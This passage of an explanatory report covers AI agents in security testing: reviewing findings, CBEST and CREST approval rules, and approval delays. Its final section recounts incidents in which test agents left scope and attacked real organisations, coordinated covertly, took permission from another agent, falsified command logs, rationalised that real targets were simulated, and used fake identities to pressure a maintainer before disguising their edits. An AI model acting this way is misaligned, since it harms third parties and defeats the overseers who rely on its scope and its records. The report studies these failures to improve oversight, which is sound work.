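Suppose an agent reports 100 findings and a person needs an hour to check each. The table compares the valid finding rates of the two ARTEMIS versions.

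| | 55% valid | 82% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to check all 100 findings | 100 | 100 |
| Hours spent on false positives | 45 | 18 |
| Hours of checking per valid finding | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Findings to check to obtain 82 valid ones | 149 | 100 |

The more accurate agent reduces wasted effort by 27 hours, but the reviewer still works 100 hours because the total depends on the number of findings. At $60 an hour, the review costs $6,000 with either agent.

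An hour per finding may be far too little. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that each report to curl took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At that rate, checking 100 findings would take 150 to 1,200 hours. False positives would account for about 68 to 540 of those hours if 55% of the findings were valid, and 27 to 216 if 82% were. Most clients wouldn't put three people on every finding, so these figures are more useful as a warning about difficult software than as a typical budget.

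Stenberg's slides quote an example from the vendor Contrast Security in which scanning a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

Maintainers can waste more time on invalid reports even as reports become more accurate. In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, and nearly all of them turned out not to be vulnerabilities. By May 2026, it was receiving more than one a day. If 15% or 16% of those were genuine, about six a week were not, so the number of unconfirmed reports had roughly tripled although the valid rate had also tripled. Stenberg adds that better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a claim about a function that doesn't exist, but has to understand a real bug before deciding whether it is a security risk.

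### How well people review findings

There is little direct evidence on whether fluent writing leads people to accept false security findings, and the nearest observations come from programming. Stenberg suspects that some people who send AI-written code to curl don't understand what their agent produced. In code review, he finds that people catch things AI reviewers miss, but the AI reviewers often still find a problem or two after the people have finished. This is one maintainer's experience in a neighbouring field. It gives some reason to think that combining human and automated review would also work best for security findings, but it doesn't show how much better.

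The Mythos scan of curl suggests that experts can resist confident wording. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Three of the others were behaviours that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. But these reviewers had worked on the code for years. A consultant with a deadline and 100 findings about an unfamiliar network would find it much harder to tell a documented limitation from a flaw.

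The length of AI-written reports makes this worse. Stenberg complains that every report now runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself. His *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026) asks reporters to write the first paragraph themselves and explain the problem and its consequences in a few sentences. He argues that someone who can't do this doesn't yet understand the flaw well enough to report it. A testing firm could require the same of its staff before sending an AI-drafted finding to a client.

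Reviewers can also wrongly reject a real weakness. Curl's public process offers some protection, because anyone can object to a decision and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. In an ordinary penetration test, the client may never hear about findings a reviewer removed.

### Why review can't reveal missed findings

A reviewer works through the findings in a report, and a missed finding isn't among them. Noumi and colleagues define two measures that show the problem. If *R* is the set of reported weaknesses and *V* the set of weaknesses that really exist, then:

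precision = |R ∩ V| / |R|

recall = |R ∩ V| / |V|

Precision is the valid finding rate, and a reviewer can calculate it by checking every item in *R*. Recall is the share of existing weaknesses that the report contains, and calculating it requires the size of *V*, which nobody knows on a real network. Suppose a report lists ten weaknesses and eight prove real, so precision is 80%. If the network has ten weaknesses in total, recall is also 80%, but if it has 40, recall is 20%. The report and the review would look identical in both cases. Removing the two false findings raises precision to 100% but does not change recall.

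The curl team reviewed the results of a Mythos scan in May and confirmed one vulnerability. According to AISLE (2026), the project announced a record 18 with its release of 24 June. AISLE is a company whose AI analyser found six of them, including the oldest flaw ever reported in curl. Maintainers may already have fixed some of the 18 when Mythos scanned the code, but AISLE attributes the record to research that followed the announcement of the scan's result. Even a careful review of the Mythos report could not have revealed flaws that the report didn't list.

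A second test gives a rough estimate of what the first one missed. If one tester finds 20 real weaknesses, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the first tester found 10 of the second's 15, or two-thirds. If that share holds for the whole network, there are about 30 weaknesses. But this assumes the two testers don't tend to find the same ones. Two agents running on the same model probably do, so their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

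### Independent reproduction and its limits

The main defence against false findings is to have someone other than the agent repeat the attack and look for different evidence of success. The software company GitLab does this with reports that arrive through HackerOne. HackerOne's staff validate the reports first, then GitLab instructs its engineers, in its *HackerOne Process*, to "trust but verify" that work, with a separate environment for reproduction tests. The review of 111 studies that Markovic summarises likewise warns against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded.

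A second check on an agent's findings adds little if it repeats the first one's errors. Suppose 55 of 100 findings are real, and a check passes 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones. About 50 real findings and 14 false ones pass, so 79% of those remaining are real. A second, equally accurate check raises this to 92% if its errors are unrelated to the first one's, but the figure stays at 79% if it makes the same errors. Noumi and colleagues derive this result for software that scores attacks on AI models, but the reasoning applies to any pair of checks. In the Stanford trial, for example, ARTEMIS's check of a failed login probably repeated the original error.

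Stricter checking also rejects more real weaknesses. In this example, the two independent checks wrongly discard about ten of the 55. A firm can reduce the damage by keeping discarded findings on a separate list and having a person recheck any that would be serious if true.

Models have made it easier to reproduce a flaw, because they can now write a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw on demand. Stenberg says this used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". But a reproducer doesn't show that the behavior it triggers is a security problem. The findings in Anthropic's November scan came with reproducers, and the maintainers still decided that 40 of the 45 were not vulnerabilities. Models often write reproducers that rely on a sequence of unusual settings no real application would use. Someone who knows how people use the software has to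 judge whether an attacker could benefit from the flaw.

Repeating an attack on a live network repeats the risk of a crash or a locked account, so a reviewer may have to work on a copy that differs from the original. If the reviewer can't reproduce a finding, it may be false, but an engineer may also have changed the system since the test, or the agent may have altered it during the first attack.

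Reproducing a flaw doesn't test the proposed patch. In the one November finding that was completely wrong, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Other patches in the same batch were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the fix themselves. A client therefore needs to review a model's proposed patch as carefully as the finding, and repeat the attack after applying the patch.

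## Who may let an AI act in threat-led tests of financial firms

Threat-led tests run on the live systems that customers depend on. A reviewer can correct a false finding in a report later, but no one can undo a crash that stopped a bank's payments, so someone must be able to refuse a dangerous step before a tester or an agent takes it. The UK's CBEST scheme gives that power to a few senior people at the firm under test. Its rules date from before agents could carry out a long attack alone, and testing firms are now working out for themselves how much to let an agent do.

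### Who controls a CBEST test

The Bank of England's supervisory arm and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly agree on a list of firms to test. A firm can also ask for a test, or face one after an incident. According to the Bank of England's guide, a test takes nine to 12 months on average, including an attack phase of about 14 weeks. The table shows who makes the main decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it |
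|---|---|
| Whether to hold the test | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's agreement |
| Which business services to attack | The regulator |
| Which systems behind those services to include | The firm's control group proposes them and agrees them with the regulator |
| What kinds of harm the testers should try to show | The regulator and the control group jointly |
| Which attack scenarios to use | The threat-intelligence firm writes them; the firm and the regulator agree them |
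| Whether to halt the attack | The control group, at any time |
| Whether the testers' work meets the standard | Certified staff at the testing firm |

The regulator orders and oversees the test, but the firm manages the risk. One executive at the firm is accountable for the whole exercise. The control group can order a halt as soon as it worries about damage to a system or disruption to a service. In the invented test of an insurer, the four managers used this power when they refused to let the testers touch the payments machine.

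The financial firm's contracts with its testers must cover confidentiality, scope, and what both sides do if something breaks. The test can't go ahead until the firm has confirmed to the regulator that these contracts exist. The testing firm must make sure it has permission for every system in scope, or it could breach the Computer Misuse Act.

If an agent crashed the insurer's payments machine anyway, the insurer's executive would have to explain to the regulator how the control group had managed the risk. The testing firm would have to show that it had permission and followed the agreed plan, and the contract would probably settle who pays. The regulators accept no responsibility for losses from relying on their guide. The guide doesn't list the model's developer among the parties, so a testing firm that wanted the developer to share the cost would need a separate agreement.

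### What the CBEST guide leaves open

The current edition of the guide dates from 2024 and was still on the Bank of England's website in May 2026. Its chapters on roles, risk management and procurement don't mention AI. They neither allow nor forbid a testing firm to use an agent, so firms have to apply rules that the regulators wrote with human testers in mind.

Under one rule, certified individuals sign off "all major activities and deliverables" for the testing firm. A human tester might take a few dozen important steps in a week. In the trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, the model's logs averaged about 5,300 records per eight-hour run. Nobody could sign off every entry in such a log, so someone has to decide which actions count as major. A certified tester might sign off the attack plan and let the agent carry it out, or sign off each attack on a live service. Both approaches seem to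 fit the wording, but the second gives people far more control.

The guide also tells financial firms to alert the regulator if they suspect a testing firm is using underqualified staff for important work. An AI agent isn't staff, but if one did most of the attacking while a single certified tester watched, the financial firm might reasonably ask whether the test still met the standard it was paying for. The regulators could settle this with a sentence or two in the next edition.

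Secrecy makes approval harder to arrange. Only the control group may know about the test, and the firm needs the regulator's consent to add anyone to the group. If the firm warns its own security team, the testers are supposed to report the firm for manipulating the result. So when an agent needs permission at night, it can't ask most of the staff on duty at the firm, because they are the people it is testing.

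### What 26 testing firms told CREST

The best evidence on current practice comes from a study of AI in threat-led testing, published in November 2026 by CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits security testing firms and handles accreditation for CBEST. The study is based on answers from 26 providers and two industry discussions. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the main results. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of firms, assuming all 26 answered each question.

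| Answer | Share | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Uses AI beyond experiments | 81% | 21 |
| Expects AI to support at least 40% of its threat-led testing tasks within a year | 65% | 17 |
| Sending client information to an outside AI service needs the client's explicit approval | 92% | 24 |
| Autonomous testing actions need the client's explicit approval | 62% | 16 |

Providers most often use AI in live work for reporting and assessment, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. Eleven regulated providers answered questions about who may carry out an attack. None lets AI perform testing activities on its own, but one commercial provider does.

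This difference makes some sense. A company that orders a test for its own purposes can accept more risk in return for a cheaper or broader test. When a regulator orders a test of a payment service, many of the people a crash would harm have no say in how the testers work.

Despite this result, AI can influence important decisions in regulated tests, such as which intelligence the testers take seriously and which scenarios they choose. Those choices shape the 14 weeks that follow. Of the providers that use AI to imitate particular attackers, 86% say it has made the imitation more accurate and realistic, but they were judging their own work. The study also warns that biases in models and their training data could introduce generic patterns that make different attackers look alike. An insurer could then pay for a test modelled on one extortion gang and get one modelled on an average of many.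 Requiring people to approve each attack wouldn't reveal the problem, because no single step would look dangerous.

Testers can use AI to impersonate people, for example by cloning a manager's voice to see whether an employee will reset a password without checking who is calling. The client can approve the call, but the employee who receives it hasn't agreed to it and may feel humiliated afterwards. The study says testers need a justification, authorisation and safeguards in proportion to the possible harm.

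### How much a small survey can show

Even if the 26 providers were a random sample, the true share using AI beyond experiments could be from about 62% to 91%. The finding about autonomy is even less precise. If 24% of all regulated providers let AI act alone, a random sample of 11 would include none that do about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The study therefore supports the claim that autonomy is uncommon in regulated tests, but not that it never happens.

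The providers also presumably chose whether to take part, which a margin of error doesn't account for. Suppose that half of all providers use AI beyond experiments, and that they are four times as likely as the rest to answer a survey about AI. Then 80% of the answers would come from AI users, almost exactly what CREST found. The survey could instead understate how many providers let AI act alone, because a firm that does so in a regulated test might not want to tell the body that accredits it.

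Even a small sample can show that something exists. One answer is enough to show that a commercial provider allows autonomous testing, and 11 answers show that a firm can still run regulated tests without it.

CREST had already surveyed penetration testing more generally in *AI in Penetration Testing*, a report published in March 2026. Simpson (2026), announcing the report for CREST, writes that the respondents were CREST-accredited organisations in several regions and that they relied heavily on people for the riskier stages of a test. CREST found that 69% of the organisations used AI in some form. 47% used it for reporting and 44% for scanning and listing possible targets, but only 9% used autonomous agents.

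The difference between 69% in March and 81% in November is weak evidence of growth, because the surveys covered different groups and the second counted only use beyond experiments. CREST's summary of the March survey also doesn't give the number of respondents. A better sign of growth is that 76% of the firms in the March survey said they had increased their own use over the previous year.

Both surveys show less delegation than the one by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in which more than a third of users mainly set a goal and supervised. Differences in the questions probably explain part of the gap, since a supervised agent may not count as autonomous. Yu and colleagues also asked individuals, while CREST asked companies, which may not know how their testers work when a deadline is close.

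### Why providers worry about client data

In CREST's November study, 92% of providers wanted explicit client approval for sending data to an outside AI service, and 62% wanted it for letting an AI act autonomously. Providers seem to have been asked which uses most clearly need approval, so the other 38% may still think a client should approve autonomous actions. When providers ranked the risks to their work, 68% put scope and operational control in their top three, and the same share put client data and confidentiality there.

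The CBEST guide requires a financial firm to remove personal information and technical details, such as network addresses, system names and configurations, from a report before sharing it with the regulator. An agent that runs on a cloud service needs those details to choose its next step, so the testing firm would be sending the model's developer information that even the regulator doesn't receive. A breach at the developer could then expose the financial firm's weaknesses before its engineers had fixed them.

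Pogorelec lists what a client should ask about: where the provider processes and stores data, how long it keeps it, whether anyone trains models on it, which subcontractors are involved and who has access. Kucinic, writing for the Canadian testing firm Packetlabs in *What CREST's New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, gives one example of an answer. He writes that client data isn't sent to public AI services or used to train models, and that the company puts these commitments in its statements of work. A client can enforce a promise in a contract more easily than one on a website. But "public AI services" might not include a private account with a cloud provider, so the client would still need to ask about that.

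A provider can avoid sending client data to an outside company by running a downloadable model on its own machines. An agent using that model could still go outside the test's scope or crash a server, so the contract should treat permission to use client data and permission to act as separate.

### The accreditation that opened in July 2026

On 28 July 2026, CREST began accepting applications from firms that want an independent assessment of how they use AI. The launch announcement (Simpson, 2026) describes two sets of requirements that CREST added to its existing standards. Domain 7, "Responsible AI Use", is part of the general requirements for companies and covers governance, oversight, transparency and the firm's own use of AI. Annex B, "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", is part of the penetration testing standard and is meant to ensure that AI supports professional judgement without lowering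 the quality of the test.

CREST emails the full requirements to people who fill in a form, according to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*. Its public pages describe them only in outline. The accreditation builds on nine principles that CREST does publish in full. They aren't the requirements themselves, but they give a fair idea of what CREST expects:

- **Oversight.** Competent people keep oversight of AI-enabled work, "including autonomous or semi-autonomous activities". They review outputs, challenge decisions and step in where needed. Technical and procedural controls keep the AI within its authorised purpose.
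- **Records.** The firm documents how it uses AI and how it checks the results. It keeps records so that its own staff or outsiders can trace and review the work where appropriate.
- **Disclosure.** The firm tells clients about AI use that may affect the service, their data, decisions, contracts or risk. It explains the limitations as well as the benefits, and tells clients whether their data may train models or leave an agreed country.

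The principle on oversight allows for autonomous activity, and none of the nine principles requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. A firm could let an agent act alone, watch its logs and step in when something looked wrong, and still follow the principles as written. An assessor can also interpret words such as "relevant", "proportionate" and "where appropriate" strictly or loosely, and a client can't tell from the certificate which interpretation the assessor used.

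Another principle is that firms should plan for an AI service that fails or becomes unavailable. This is useful because a client could mistake runs cut short by an outage, like those in Erdem's 400-run study, for attacks that the network resisted.

The accreditation is optional, and firms can remain ordinary members without it. It has more force than a voluntary pledge because it comes under CREST's complaints and discipline process, according to CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026). CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) lets it investigate members and, where appropriate, make them change their policies and procedures. This helps a client after something has gone wrong, if the client notices and complains.

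More than 50 CREST members had started the process of getting its accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing by launch day, and the first ten firms received it in early September. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They come from seven countries, including the UK, Canada, India, the United Arab Emirates and the US, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*.

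The ten firms may use AI to very different degrees. Packetlabs, for instance, reports that 95% of its testing is manual. The certificate indicates that a firm manages its AI in a way CREST accepts. CREST's outline includes no minimum valid finding rate or limit on missed findings, so a buyer who wants to know how often a firm's agent is wrong still has to ask the firm.

The industry also wrote these standards largely for itself. CREST developed them with a working group of testing firms and others. In *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity*, CREST thanks the chief executive of Closed Door Security, one of the first ten firms to pass, for contributing to that group. Trade bodies commonly work this way because the people who understand the work are the ones who do it. But those people have a commercial reason to prefer requirements they can already meet.

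None of this yet covers threat-led testing specifically. In September 2026, CREST still listed requirements for the use of AI in threat-led tests as "coming soon". Until they appear, the control group and the testing firm have to agree which actions need a person's permission.

### When waiting for approval changes the result

Human approval can prevent harm, but it slows the simulated attacker. A CBEST test assesses how well a firm detects and responds to an attack, and Pogorelec reports CREST's warning that approval delays could affect that assessment. If an agent has to wait for approval while the defenders keep working, the defenders may look faster than they are.

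If an agent asks for approval 60 times during a test and each answer takes ten minutes, it waits ten hours in total. That is only about 0.4% of a 14-week attack phase, but it would delay a fast agent considerably. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours, so ten hours of waiting would make it 65% longer. Its fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, would take almost three times as long.

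The timing of the delays matters more than their total length. Suppose the agent sets off an alarm and then needs 60 minutes to reach the customer records, while the defenders need 90 minutes to notice the alarm and isolate the machine. In a real attack, the defenders would be half an hour too late. But if the agent had to wait for six of the 60 approvals on the way, it would take 120 minutes, and the defenders would stop it with half an hour to spare.

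More generally, let *A* be the time the attacker needs after the first alarm, *D* the time the defenders need to stop it, and *W* the time spent waiting for approval. The defenders would stop a real attack if D < A, but they pass the test if D < A + W. The test therefore gives the wrong answer whenever:

A ≤ D < A + W

In this example, the insurer would wrongly pass if its defenders took anywhere from 60 minutes to just under two hours.

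Delay can make the defenders look worse as well as better. Some real intruders work slowly on purpose, because a burst of activity is easier to spot than the same activity spread over several days. An agent that pauses before each step may likewise set off fewer alarms than one that runs freely. The effect also depends on whom the testers are imitating. A ten-minute pause is realistic enough if the threat-intelligence firm has chosen a gang whose members type their own commands and don't work weekends, but it seriously distorts the test if the imitated attacker also uses agents.

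Human testers already face some of this problem, because they also call the control group before a risky step, as the insurer's testers did. But a person working by hand may have other things to do while waiting, and rarely moves so fast that a ten-minute wait decides the outcome.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Asking for approval only before risky steps would reduce the delay. If 12 of the 60 steps could cause damage or touch something sensitive, the total wait falls from ten hours to two. If only one of the six steps after the alarm is risky, *W* falls from 60 minutes to ten, and the test gives a misleading result only when the defenders take between 60 and 70 minutes. Rapid7 plans something similar for its own system.

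Someone or something then has to decide which steps are risky. If a model does this and wrongly labels 5% of risky steps as safe, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one of the 12 goes ahead without approval, assuming the errors are independent. A fixed list of actions that always need approval would be more predictable, but it has to cover the firm's systems as well as the types of action, because a login attempt that is harmless on one machine can lock the only administrator out of another.

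Preset limits avoid the wait. Pogorelec mentions network restrictions, access permissions, monitoring and stop conditions. Software can block a connection to a forbidden address in a fraction of a second, at any hour, regardless of how tired anyone is. If the limit is built into the testers' own tools, the defenders won't notice it. These limits work well for scope, because the parties can mostly list the systems in advance. They work less well for damage, because a list of addresses can't stop an agent from crashing a server it is allowed to test.

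CREST's study also recommends that testers document any change to the conditions of the test and consider how it affects their conclusions. In the insurer's case, the testers would record that the defenders stopped the agent after 90 minutes and that it had spent about half of that time waiting. Recording the delays takes almost no effort, and it lets the testers tell the regulator that the defenders contained the attack in the test but would probably have lost to an attacker who didn't wait.

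Subtracting the delays gives only an approximate figure, however. While the agent waited, its connection may have stayed open and given an analyst more time to notice it. The defenders may also have changed a password that the agent would otherwise have used. The corrected figure becomes less reliable the more often the agent stops, so good records work best when the agent needs fewer approvals.

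### When approval becomes routine

Critics of human approval also doubt that it prevents as much harm as it seems to. A person who approves dozens of harmless requests in a row may stop reading them. The headline of TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) states the broader argument, which is about companies that will soon run thousands of agents. A threat-led test involves far fewer agents, but the approver has the same problem. If one of the 60 requests is dangerous, an approver who always says yes would be right about the other 59.

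An approver can also read a request and still make the wrong decision. In the trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, a tester picked a forbidden network from the model's list of options. A request such as "Continue with option two?" gives the approver almost no information. It needs to state which machine the agent would act on, who owns it, whether it is in the written scope and what could break.

Asking less often may also keep approval from becoming routine. With 12 requests instead of 60, a single dangerous request makes up 8% of what the approver sees instead of under 2%, and the approver has five times as long for each. Fewer approvals could therefore make a test both more realistic and safer, provided that the dangerous step is among the 12. If the steps that need approval are chosen poorly, the agent may carry out the dangerous one without asking.

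A testing firm could measure how attentive its approvers are by mixing in a few false requests that anyone who read them would refuse, such as one to enter the insurer's payroll system, which is out of scope. The software would have to block these actions even if they were approved, so that the test harmed no one. An approver who accepts two out of eight false requests isn't protecting the client very well.

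The firm must also decide who receives the requests. A certified tester can judge whether an attack is likely to crash a server, but usually doesn't know what the server does for the business. The control group knows, but its members are senior managers with other jobs and can't answer 60 requests in ten minutes each. It seems sensible for the tester to approve ordinary risky steps and for the control group to decide only on those that could interrupt a live service. At least one member of the group would have to be reachable at night. Otherwise the agent must stop at the first such step and wait until morning, and the firm won't learn how its night shift would handle a continuing attack.

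## Security tests in which AI agents reached real organisations

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI disclosed that AI agents had acted against real companies or people during security tests. Nobody approved the agents' individual steps, so a control group had no chance to refuse dangerous ones. The four organisations were measuring how well models can hack practice targets, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, rather than testing a client's network. But the agents faced decisions that also arise in commercial tests, such as whether a target was in scope, and they got some of them badly wrong.

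| Tests of | What the testers authorised | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Attacking a practice program through one named flaw, without internet access | Hugging Face and users of two other services | Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
| Anthropic's models | Finding hidden data in a fictional network, without internet access | Three organisations, plus others in a case found later | Anthropic searched its old test records from 23 July |
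| Seven models, by AISI | Solving a simulated network, with internet access | An open-source maintainer and other members of the public | A security alert on 28 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | A security evaluation by an outside company | An unidentified company | A press report in early August |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a practice program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only one named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation of the incident for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another.

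About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and used an account belonging to a customer of a third company.

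The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks with no solution. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. The agents treated the one-flaw rule as something a scorer might catch them breaking, and hardly considered it a limit on what they were allowed to do.

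Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, noting that "GO authorization arrived". An approval rule is useless if an agent accepts permission from another agent, so the scaffold has to check that a named person gave the permission. A few agents refused, one because the attack was "clearly unethical", but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

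Some agents also falsified their records. Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it had run another. These were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. If a testing firm relies on an agent's log to show what happened on a client's network, it would be wise to keep a separate network log that the agent can't reach.

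OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary, according to a technical report by OpenAI. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. Staff rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

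Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an alert about activity on its internal systems.

OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym and restricted access to the research model that carried out most of the attack. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is given tools in testing or training, OpenAI now requires its reasoning to be monitored. OpenAI's existing monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it had not been running them on these tests. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so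 the responders in June would have needed a reason to let the run continue.

### Real companies mistaken for practice targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. All six runs used challenges from Irregular, the company whose tests of GPT-6 Astra appear above. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

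In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. The model had trouble reaching the practice target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also deleted records. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real and kept going, in two of them reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise.

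Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". But it persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the systems was 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged.

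In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as unrelated to the challenge.

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on 23 July and began notifying the organisations four days later. Some of the intrusions dated from April, and neither of the two organisations it managed to reach at first had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unable to abandon its task and then broke into third parties. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

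The January case and the impossible ExploitGym tasks suggest that preventing agents from stopping early carries a risk. If a scaffold like ARTEMIS keeps an agent working after it has run out of permitted options, the agent may try forbidden ones. A scaffold therefore needs to let an agent report that a task is impossible, and a person needs to check the claim.

Irregular also ran the test in which Meta's model broke into another company. Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that Muse Spark 1.1 "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access. The Information's sources said the model also altered the company's internal systems, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. Irregular said the model had not escaped from a test environment or carried out a sophisticated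 attack.

*Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts. Until it did, outsiders could not judge whether the model had recognised its target as real. The two sets of cases do show how errors at one supplier can affect several customers. A commercial tester that buys its agent or test environment from a supplier runs the same risk.

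Anthropic has since increased its monitoring and set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without safeguards. It also gives new models a deliberately misconfigured challenge that has no permitted solution, to see whether they stop.

### An agent that tried to deceive a maintainer

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* finds that in ten of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

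In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. As part of the same effort, the agent sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

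When professional testers clone a manager's voice, the client can at least authorise the call. But the maintainer had no connection with AISI or its simulated network, so nobody involved in the test could have given permission.

Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The runs were therefore not fully independent, which makes the count of ten harder to interpret.

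The behaviour began on 25 July, when nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. AISI is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and checking that each task has a permitted solution.

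### What the testers got wrong and what the models chose

The incidents look like carelessness or like disobedience depending on which decisions one examines.

| Tests of | Testers' errors | Models' choices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models | Set tasks with no solution; let a run continue after an alert; left monitors off | Left the test environment and attacked a company that many recognised as out of scope |
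| Anthropic's models | Left the internet open while telling the model it was closed; used a real company's name; set no limits on the search | Explained away signs that a target was real, or attacked it regardless |
| Seven models, by AISI | In some runs, wrongly led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution; didn't forbid contact with outsiders | Invented identities, pressed a maintainer and disguised earlier actions |
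| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Left the internet open | Exploited a flaw in an outside service |

Bri Kopecki, an engineer at IBM, argues that carelessness caused the incidents: "This is not evil AI". In this view, the models lacked proper rules and did what a hacking test requires. Carelessness explains well why the incidents happened where they did. The Anthropic and Meta cases would almost certainly not have occurred if internet access had been closed off, and the naming mistake explains why one company became a target. Impossible tasks also seem to have driven the attack on Hugging Face. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

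Carelessness is a weaker explanation for what agents did once they had reason to stop. OpenAI's agents had a rule about method and broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal. In some of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 targeted real people even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. Models also behaved differently in the same exercise. AISI reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

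In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs that its target was real were clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now blames "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as well as the open connection.

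In the reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearly written scope might have prevented most of the harm it did. The research model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself, but it carried on in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

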